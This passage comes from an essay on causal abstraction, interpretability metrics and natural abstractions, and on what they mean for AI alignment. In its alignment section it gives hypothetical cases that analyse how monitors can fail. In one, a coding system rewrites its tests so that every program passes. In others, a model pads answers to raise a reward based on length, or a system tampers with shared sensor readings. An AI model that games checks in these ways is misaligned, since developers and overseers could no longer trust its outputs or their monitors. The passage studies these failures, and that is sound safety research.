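An intervention can also put a network into a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that swapping coordinates between points in almost any shape, except a box with sides parallel to the axes, eventually produces a point outside that shape. In their measurements, three common methods also moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding a difference between averages, replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search.

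Some divergence is harmless. Suppose the next layer computes h₁ − h₂ and 2h₁ − 2h₂. Adding 1 to both h₁ and h₂ changes neither result, even if the new state never occurs naturally. Such changes lie in the null space of the layer's weights. They do not affect a claim about the layer's output, but they could affect a claim about a single weight, because the product of each weight and its input changes.

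Other divergence activates parts of the network that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct a network that assigns an input to class A if the total activity of three hidden units is positive. Each class has two kinds of input. To turn a B into an A, they add the difference between the average states of the two classes.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
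| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention works for both kinds of B, but for the first kind it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. In a talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found "a" pathway with some function and claiming to have found "the" pathway. The experiment supports only the first claim about unit 3.

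Activity in unit 3 can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network can choose a class C, depending partly on a context value. After the intervention on the first kind of B, it chooses A if the context value is below 0.75 and C if it is above. Without the intervention, it chooses C only if the context value exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only low context values would miss the side effect.

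Grant and colleagues use a counterfactual latent loss to reduce divergence. For each intervention, they average natural states that already have the values the intervention is meant to produce, then train the alignment map to keep the altered state close to that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding this loss with a small weight reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, divergence was 0.032 after training on behaviour and 0.007 after training on the loss alone, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting maps also worked better on classes outside the training set.

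Grant and colleagues describe this as an initial step, since a smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out. The average of natural states can be unnatural. In the three-unit example, the average of the two A states activates none of the units, so the network does not assign it to A.

The repair also brings back an observational standard, because we now judge an intervention by how closely its result resembles undisturbed activity. This standard is useful but can conflict with the purpose of intervening. In the film network, finding out whether A or B matters requires a state in which they differ, and a rule that allowed only natural states would prohibit this experiment. We can trust the experiment's result because we know that the next layer depends on A and not on B in every state, including those that never occur naturally.

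It is also not enough that the network sometimes produces the altered state. In the gender example, the swap produced (0, 1), which could be the model's normal state for "the children". We can detect the swap because (0, 1) is unlike the model's states for other sentences about a woman.

### Deciding what counts as an intervention

Interventional consistency depends on which interventions the modeller allows, and on which actions count as those interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues formalise the problem behind their story of the experimenter and his colleague. They consider four reasonable rules:

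- If an action has the results that a model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller considers.
- An action does not count as an intervention if it creates a dependence that the causal graph rules out.

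Together, these rules are circular. They imply that any action changing the distribution counts as an intervention exactly when its results match the model's prediction, so every model that fits the undisturbed data passes every test.

One solution is to drop the first rule and accept only perfect interventions, which make the variables they set independent of their usual causes. For example, a model in which only total cholesterol affects heart disease, fitted to Spirtes and Scheines's original population, predicts a risk of 0.4 at a low total and 0.61 at a medium one. If a trial kept everyone's LDL low and randomly assigned people to low or high HDL, their totals would be low or medium, but their actual risks would be 0.4 and 0.1, respectively. Under this restriction, the trial would refute the model. A defender could not explain the mismatch by saying that the trial also changed how the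 disease responds to the total, because that change would not be a perfect intervention on the disease.

If the trial instead gives everyone a medium total, the risk is 0.1 for the whole group. The disease can no longer vary with the total, so the defender can say that the trial set both variables perfectly. Under this defence, the model can be refuted, but only with a suitable experiment.

The problem is less serious for individual units in a neural network, because researchers know exactly which numbers they have overwritten. The problem returns when they claim to have set "the carry". Distributed alignment search selects directions because swapping them makes the model agree with the algorithm. Researchers treat the swap as an intervention on the carry because of this agreement on the training examples, so the same agreement cannot also be independent evidence that the model uses a carry.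 Agreement on new kinds of input is better evidence.

The test also takes the variables as given. Jørgensen and colleagues show that for any choice of variables whose distribution changes under every action, some causal model can reproduce all the resulting distributions. With more than one variable, several different models can. So fitting experimental results doesn't by itself show that the variables are the right ones.

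Sometimes different algorithms are compatible descriptions of the same network. In the shape task, a network that checks each pair for a match also implements an algorithm that checks only the first pair and does the rest in one step, because the second algorithm is the first with one variable left out. But Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that many algorithms can align with the same network, so passing the test does not make an explanation unique.

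### How well the measures detect bad explanations

Even when the variables and interventions are fixed, there are many ways to score an explanation. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty measures on ten systems whose correct high-level explanations are known. The systems include a gas of interacting particles, a population of predators and prey, a transistor-level simulation of the MOS 6502 processor, and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they also made incorrect explanations by altering the model, the summary or the conditions under which it should hold.

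Measures based on causal abstraction best separated the correct explanations from the incorrect ones. Observational measures, including predictive error and several information measures, were less reliable. The researchers also ran six smaller experiments, each involving a specific flaw that was invisible in undisturbed data or appeared only under certain interventions. No observational measure consistently detected these flaws, largely because of how the researchers chose the flaws.

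Interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the six flaws. It compares only final outputs, so it can miss errors in intermediate variables. Méloux and colleagues propose a different measure, the causal abstraction error. It resembles the abstraction error of Beckers and colleagues, but averages the error over randomly chosen interventions instead of taking the worst case. It also adds noise to variables that the explanation leaves out, to check that they have no effect. The full measure detected all six flaws, while a version without the added noise missed two.

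The film network with the extra unit C shows why the noise helps. An explanation that mentions only A passes every interchange test because C is always 0 in normal use. Setting C to 1 reveals that the explanation is incomplete.

However, no review sets C to 1, so this test relies on the kind of unnatural state that Grant and colleagues warn about. Whether the explanation has failed depends on whether it was meant to cover the network in normal use or under any change to its activations. Méloux and colleagues encountered a similar difficulty in one experiment, where the added noise sometimes pushed the system into states it could not otherwise reach. This raised the error of the correct explanation and made the incorrect one harder to detect.

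About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the incorrect explanations, though the gas needed more. The number depends mainly on how often an explanation fails, and in the compiled transformer it was inversely proportional to the failure rate. If an explanation fails in one case in 1,000, 30 random interventions have only a 3% chance of finding a failure, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000. A small sample is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has no rare failures, even serious ones.

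The study used idealised systems with summaries that the researchers built by hand, and the same team designed the new measure and the tests. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass, so a better score does not solve the problem of flexible maps.

A summary can also pass under present conditions and fail when they change. In the two-shop example, a summary model with the natural slope of 2 would stop being consistent if the cheap product's sales became more variable.

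*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) proposes that the two routes should agree across a chosen set of plausible noise distributions, a compromise between requiring agreement for one distribution and requiring it for all of them. Its learning method considers every distribution within a certain distance of the one estimated in a single environment, and looks for the summary whose average error over interventions is smallest under the worst of these distributions. A distance of zero gives the usual method, which assumes that the environment stays the same.

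Felekis and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones when the environment shifts, and also when the causal model or the map between interventions is partly wrong. The method assumes that the summary is linear, that the noise in each variable is additive, and that there are no hidden confounders. The user must also choose the distance. The theory can help account for sampling error in that choice, but data from a single environment cannot show how different future environments will be.

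## Which criterion matters for aligning AI systems

How strict a test a summary should pass depends on its use. AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, can use a concept that people share with a system in three ways. People can read the concept from the system to find out what the system has detected, change it inside the system to alter the system's behaviour, or make it the system's goal.

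### Reading a concept from a system

Suppose 80% of the programs a coding system writes are correct. Every correct program passes its tests, but so do 10% of the incorrect ones. A monitor reads from the system's activations whether a program has passed. In past records, 98% of passing programs are correct, so the reading is a good guide to correctness. The monitor needs only a stable statistical relationship, so the reading would be just as good if it came from a unit with no effect on the system's output, like unit B in the film network.

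| Situation | Programs that pass | Passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| As in the records | 82% | 98% |
| Harder tasks, with 20% of programs correct | 28% | 71% |
| Original tasks, but the system rewrites the tests so that everything passes | 100% | 80% |
| Harder tasks and rewritten tests | 100% | 20% |

When tasks get harder, we can still calculate how likely a passing program is to be correct if we assume that correctness affects passing and that the tests catch the same share of incorrect programs as before. So even inferring correctness from test results requires some causal knowledge when conditions change. Once the system rewrites its tests, a pass is no longer evidence that the program is correct.

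Training can cause the same problem. If developers reward the system whenever the monitor reports a pass, the system may learn to get a pass without writing a correct program. The monitor's reading has then become a goal, so it has to meet the standard for goals.

The case for the observational criterion is strong as long as the distribution stays the same. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent is a function of any other agent's latent that accounts for the same observables, so a person can in principle recover the natural latent from an AI system's very different model. They also argue that minds already largely converge on the same concepts. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of its possible meanings before they heard it. Engineers can merge parts of separately trained neural networks, which suggests that the networks represent things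 in similar ways.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons for this convergence. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it suits a system with limited capacity that predicts one part of the world from another. It is also the largest redundant variable, which makes it useful to a system that must keep working when it loses individual inputs. They offer both as intuitions, not theorems about what trained systems learn.

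Translation also comes before any causal test. An interchange intervention compares a network with an algorithm whose variables a researcher has already chosen. Wentworth thinks that interpretability is mainly about matching structures inside a network to structures in the world, and that this requires a theory of what the structures in the world are, according to *Natural Abstractions*, a review of his research (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023). If a system's concept of a tree differs from ours, knowing what happens when we intervene on that concept will not tell us what the system believes about trees.

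### Changing a system through a concept

People who change a concept inside a system need to know what the change will do. Suppose two coding systems each use nine units to record whether a program passed, and the units always agree in normal use. The first system releases a program if unit 1 indicates a pass, and the second if most of the nine do. A probe can read the result from any unit in either system. But overwriting unit 1 reverses the decision in the first system and doesn't change it in the second.

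So redundancy makes a concept easy to read but can make it hard to change. In the second system, reading one unit is enough to recover the result, but changing the decision requires overwriting five units. The translation theorem guarantees that we can recover the value, but it doesn't guarantee that we can find the copies that affect the decision.

A faithful explanation describes how a network produces its output. The case for causal abstraction is that two networks can behave identically in every undisturbed run and still produce their outputs in different ways. Suppose a safety team wants to stop a model from acting on a dangerous belief. If the team deletes a copy of the belief that the model does not use, its probe will no longer detect the belief, but the model will behave as before. Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions can expose this mistake, which the probe's accuracy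 would not reveal. The steering experiments described earlier showed the same gap between what a probe detects and what a model uses.

The causal requirement can be narrower than full interventional consistency. A team that will only overwrite all nine units together needs to know the effect of doing that, not the effect of every possible combination. The team still needs an experiment or knowledge of the wiring to learn that effect.

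### Making a concept the goal

A system that pursues a goal acts to raise some measure of it, so optimising a summary is itself an intervention. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for control purposes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) takes from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant a list of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. A basketball coach who uses height as a proxy for skill could run into all of them:

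- **Regressional:** height predicts skill only imperfectly, so the tallest candidate is often not the best.
- **Extremal:** the relationship between height and skill may break down among exceptionally tall people.
- **Causal:** thicker soles raise a player's measured height but not their skill.
- **Adversarial:** candidates who know the rule may stand on tiptoe.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal Goodhart as the case where the relationship between proxy and goal is not causal, so intervening on one may not affect the other. The nursery's seedlings fit this description exactly. Tying a tag to an untagged pot raises the sum of water and tag by 1. In the gardener's records, that increase predicts a 0.4 gain in the probability of flowering, but tying on the tag does not make the seedling any more likely to flower.

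The same thing can happen when developers train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate each answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a case in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to favour length, and optimising for its score gives longer answers that are no better.

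A small model shows when this happens. Let

length = informativeness + noise, and quality = informativeness + other noise,

where informativeness and the two noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. If developers generate 16 answers and keep the longest, its length averages 2.5 and its quality 1.25. Choosing among answers that the model would have written anyway is a form of observation, and long answers really are better on average. If training instead teaches the model to add 2.5 units of padding to every answer, the average quality stays at 0. Causal Goodhart therefore arises when optimisation changes how the answers come about, not when it merely selects from a fixed supply.

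Training could also lengthen answers by making them more informative, and 2.5 extra units of information would raise quality by 2.5. The effect of the goal "write longer answers" depends on the micro-realization, which the system chooses. If padding takes less effort than finding something to say, a system that optimizes only length will pad. A summary that predicts well under the natural micro-realization is therefore a poor goal, because the system has an incentive to depart from the usual mix. A summary used as a goal needs to predict well under every action the system can take.

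Interventional consistency is not sufficient either. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. They distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long, because very large discrepancies are then less rare.

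Rare large errors can do harm even without tampering. Suppose a score equals an answer's true quality, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, except that a fault adds 10 to one score in 1,000. A score of 2 almost certainly means a quality of 2. But a score of 6 is about 22 times as likely to come from a fault on an answer with quality −4 as from an answer with quality 6. Average quality rises with the score up to about 5.2 and then falls sharply. This pattern is present in the joint distribution of score and quality, so a careful observational analysis could find it, but might miss it if the records contain few extreme scores.

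The most hopeful argument for using natural latents as goals is that human values might be natural latents. Chan and colleagues explain that if most AI systems learned human values as a natural abstraction, even simple alignment methods might work, because the main task would be to direct the system toward a concept it had already learned.

Two difficulties remain. First, the theory defines the redundant information as a whole, without dividing it into separate concepts. Chan and colleagues give the example of a gear, whose rotation and temperature can both be estimated from many small patches of it. A mixture of the two is also a function of redundant information, though people wouldn't normally call it a natural concept. Likewise, if we can tell from the evidence about an action both whether it is good and whether it looks good to people, the natural latent contains both facts, and someone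 who wants to set a goal still has to separate them.

Second, redundancy offers only limited protection against tampering. Forcing the needles on nine barometers to show low pressure is harder for a system than forcing one. But if all nine send their readings through one computer, the system only has to alter the computer. The number of copies therefore matters less than whether the system can alter all their readings without changing what they measure.

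### The critique of natural abstractions

Chan, Lang and Jenner split Wentworth's programme into two hypotheses. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions are functions of information that many parts of the world contain. Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that the universality hypothesis is crucial to how difficult alignment will be, but argue that the theorems available in 2023 gave little evidence for it. Most of their objections apply even to someone who only wants to read a concept.

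Later work has done most to answer their objection about infinite limits. Wentworth's early telephone theorem concerns the information that survives along an infinitely long chain of variables. Chan and colleagues reply that useful abstractions exist at finite distances. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but noise makes it undetectable from another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and his 2025 theorems with Lorell apply to finite sets of observables and include explicit error bounds. They also come with full proofs, which answers part of the complaint that the earlier work was too informal.

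The objection about encoding is still largely open. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one system stores x and another stores such a function of x, each variable determines the other, so they share all their information, but nobody could recover x from the second system. Wentworth accepted this point too and said it had become his main line of work. The 2025 translation theorem still guarantees only that a function from one latent to the other exists, and Wentworth and Lorell note that agents must do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

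Chan and colleagues also object that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. In their example, two particles are either both on the left or both on the right, so the position of each reveals the side. Suppose each position is the centre of that side plus a small, independent normal error, with the same variance for both particles. The side is then, to a close approximation, a natural latent over the two positions. Physicists also describe such a pair by its midpoint and the distance vector between the particles. These two variables are independent, so they have only an empty natural latent.

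Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world, and that no sensible division would mix distant patches of space. One critic doubted that this rules out enough, since the midpoint of many scattered particles is a reasonable variable. The 2025 theorems do not settle the matter, because they assume that both agents have agreed on a division. This gap is serious, but it does not favour causal abstraction, which also takes its variables as given.

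Nobody has yet proved that trained systems must learn natural latents. Chan and colleagues also worried that nobody had run a major experiment on the hypothesis almost two years after Wentworth announced the project. The 2025 paper cites evidence of convergence from other researchers, but its own quantitative example is a calculation about coin flips. In a later review of the critique, one of its authors wrote, "I still stand by our critiques", but acknowledged that the two sides had seemed to disagree less than expected when they discussed the details.

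In interpretability research, Chan and colleagues argue, working out how a network transforms its inputs helps establish what its internal activations mean, so causal analysis and translation support each other. Wentworth replied that this has worked mainly for small, simple circuits, such as those that detect edges in images. He argued that a full description of a network's wiring cannot be enough by itself, because researchers already have one for every network they study. This is a good argument against relying on causal analysis alone, but it leaves open whether a theory based on joint distributions will do better on large networks.

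### Must capable agents learn causes?

The dispute would matter less if capable systems had to learn causal concepts anyway. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that supports this possibility. It concerns agents that face distributional shifts, meaning interventions on the environment that change its probabilities. An agent's regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the agent's own policy. An agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

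The coding example shows how the proof works. An agent must guess whether a program is correct without seeing the test result, and scores 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The records fit both a model in which correctness affects passing and one in which passing affects correctness. Someone then forces the tests to pass with probability p and otherwise breaks the program, and the agent knows p.

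If correctness affects passing, forcing a pass leaves 80% of programs correct. The probability of a correct program is then 0.8p, so the agent should guess "correct" when p is above 0.625. If passing affected correctness, 97.6% of programs would be correct after a forced pass, and the agent should switch at about 0.51. An outsider who finds the switching point p* can therefore calculate

P(correct | do(pass)) = 1 / (2p*).

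The agent's decisions reveal its causal beliefs, so it never has to state them. In the general proof, Richens and Everitt vary such mixtures and look for the points where the best decision changes. For almost all decision tasks that meet their assumptions, these points determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the agent's utility, including those the agent cannot observe.

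Agents with some regret reveal an approximate model. If the agent's regret may be as high as 0.05, it could switch anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, which gives estimates from 0.76 to 0.84 instead of 0.8 but still rules out 0.976. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret for small regret, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for any utility function over the same variables.

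The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment, where a local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others. Its decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility, so the theorem covers prediction and classification but not an agent that acts on the world over many steps. The best decision must also depend on the environment's probabilities. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but not its average, when only the average matters to the agent.

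Some of these limits may be less serious than they look. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents whose decisions affect the environment, because assuming that decisions have no such effect serves mainly to simplify the proofs. They also expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model. Assuming that the agent knows which shift has occurred strengthens the result, since any agent that copes with unknown shifts could also cope with known ones.

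The theorem also limits what can be learned from training data. The joint distribution of passing and correctness fits both models, so knowing it does not guarantee adaptation to every shift. Unlabelled data from the new setting can help. For example, if the tasks are known to have become harder and the pass rate falls from 82% to 28%, correctness must affect passing. Learning to generalise can therefore involve causal discovery, even when the task appears to be pure prediction.

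The theorem makes the dispute somewhat less pressing for reading and changing concepts. An agent that treated a watered seedling and a tagged one as the same would sometimes give more care to the wrong one when betting on which would flower after an intervention. A robust agent must therefore distinguish micro-states whose effects matter to its utility, but it may ignore differences that matter only to people. It may also keep purely predictive concepts, since a barometer reading is useful to any agent that cannot measure the pressure directly. A concept read from a robust agent could therefore track effects or be purely predictive, and researchers would still have to test which it is.

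A causal model can make problems with a system's goal worse. If the model includes the fact that padding lengthens an answer without improving it, the system has an easy way to raise a score based on length. The model covers how to raise the score, but not that the developers wanted something else. A capable system therefore still needs a goal that matches what the developers want even under the system's own interventions.

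The theorem does not specify how an agent represents its causal model. By "learned", Richens and Everitt mean that the agent's policy contains the same information as the model. An enormous table of the best decision for every shift would qualify, even if no part of it corresponded to a variable such as correctness. They suggest that people could extract an interpretable causal model from any sufficiently robust controller. The proof supplies a method in principle, but someone must present the agent with shifts in named variables and observe its decisions, so the extracted model is interpretable only if those variables are.

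The theorem also does not determine which variables to use. It assumes a list of variables that includes all common causes, and definite interventions on each. A robust medical agent must learn the separate effects of HDL and LDL on the heart if the list contains both, but if it contains only total cholesterol, setting the total has no single effect for the agent to learn.
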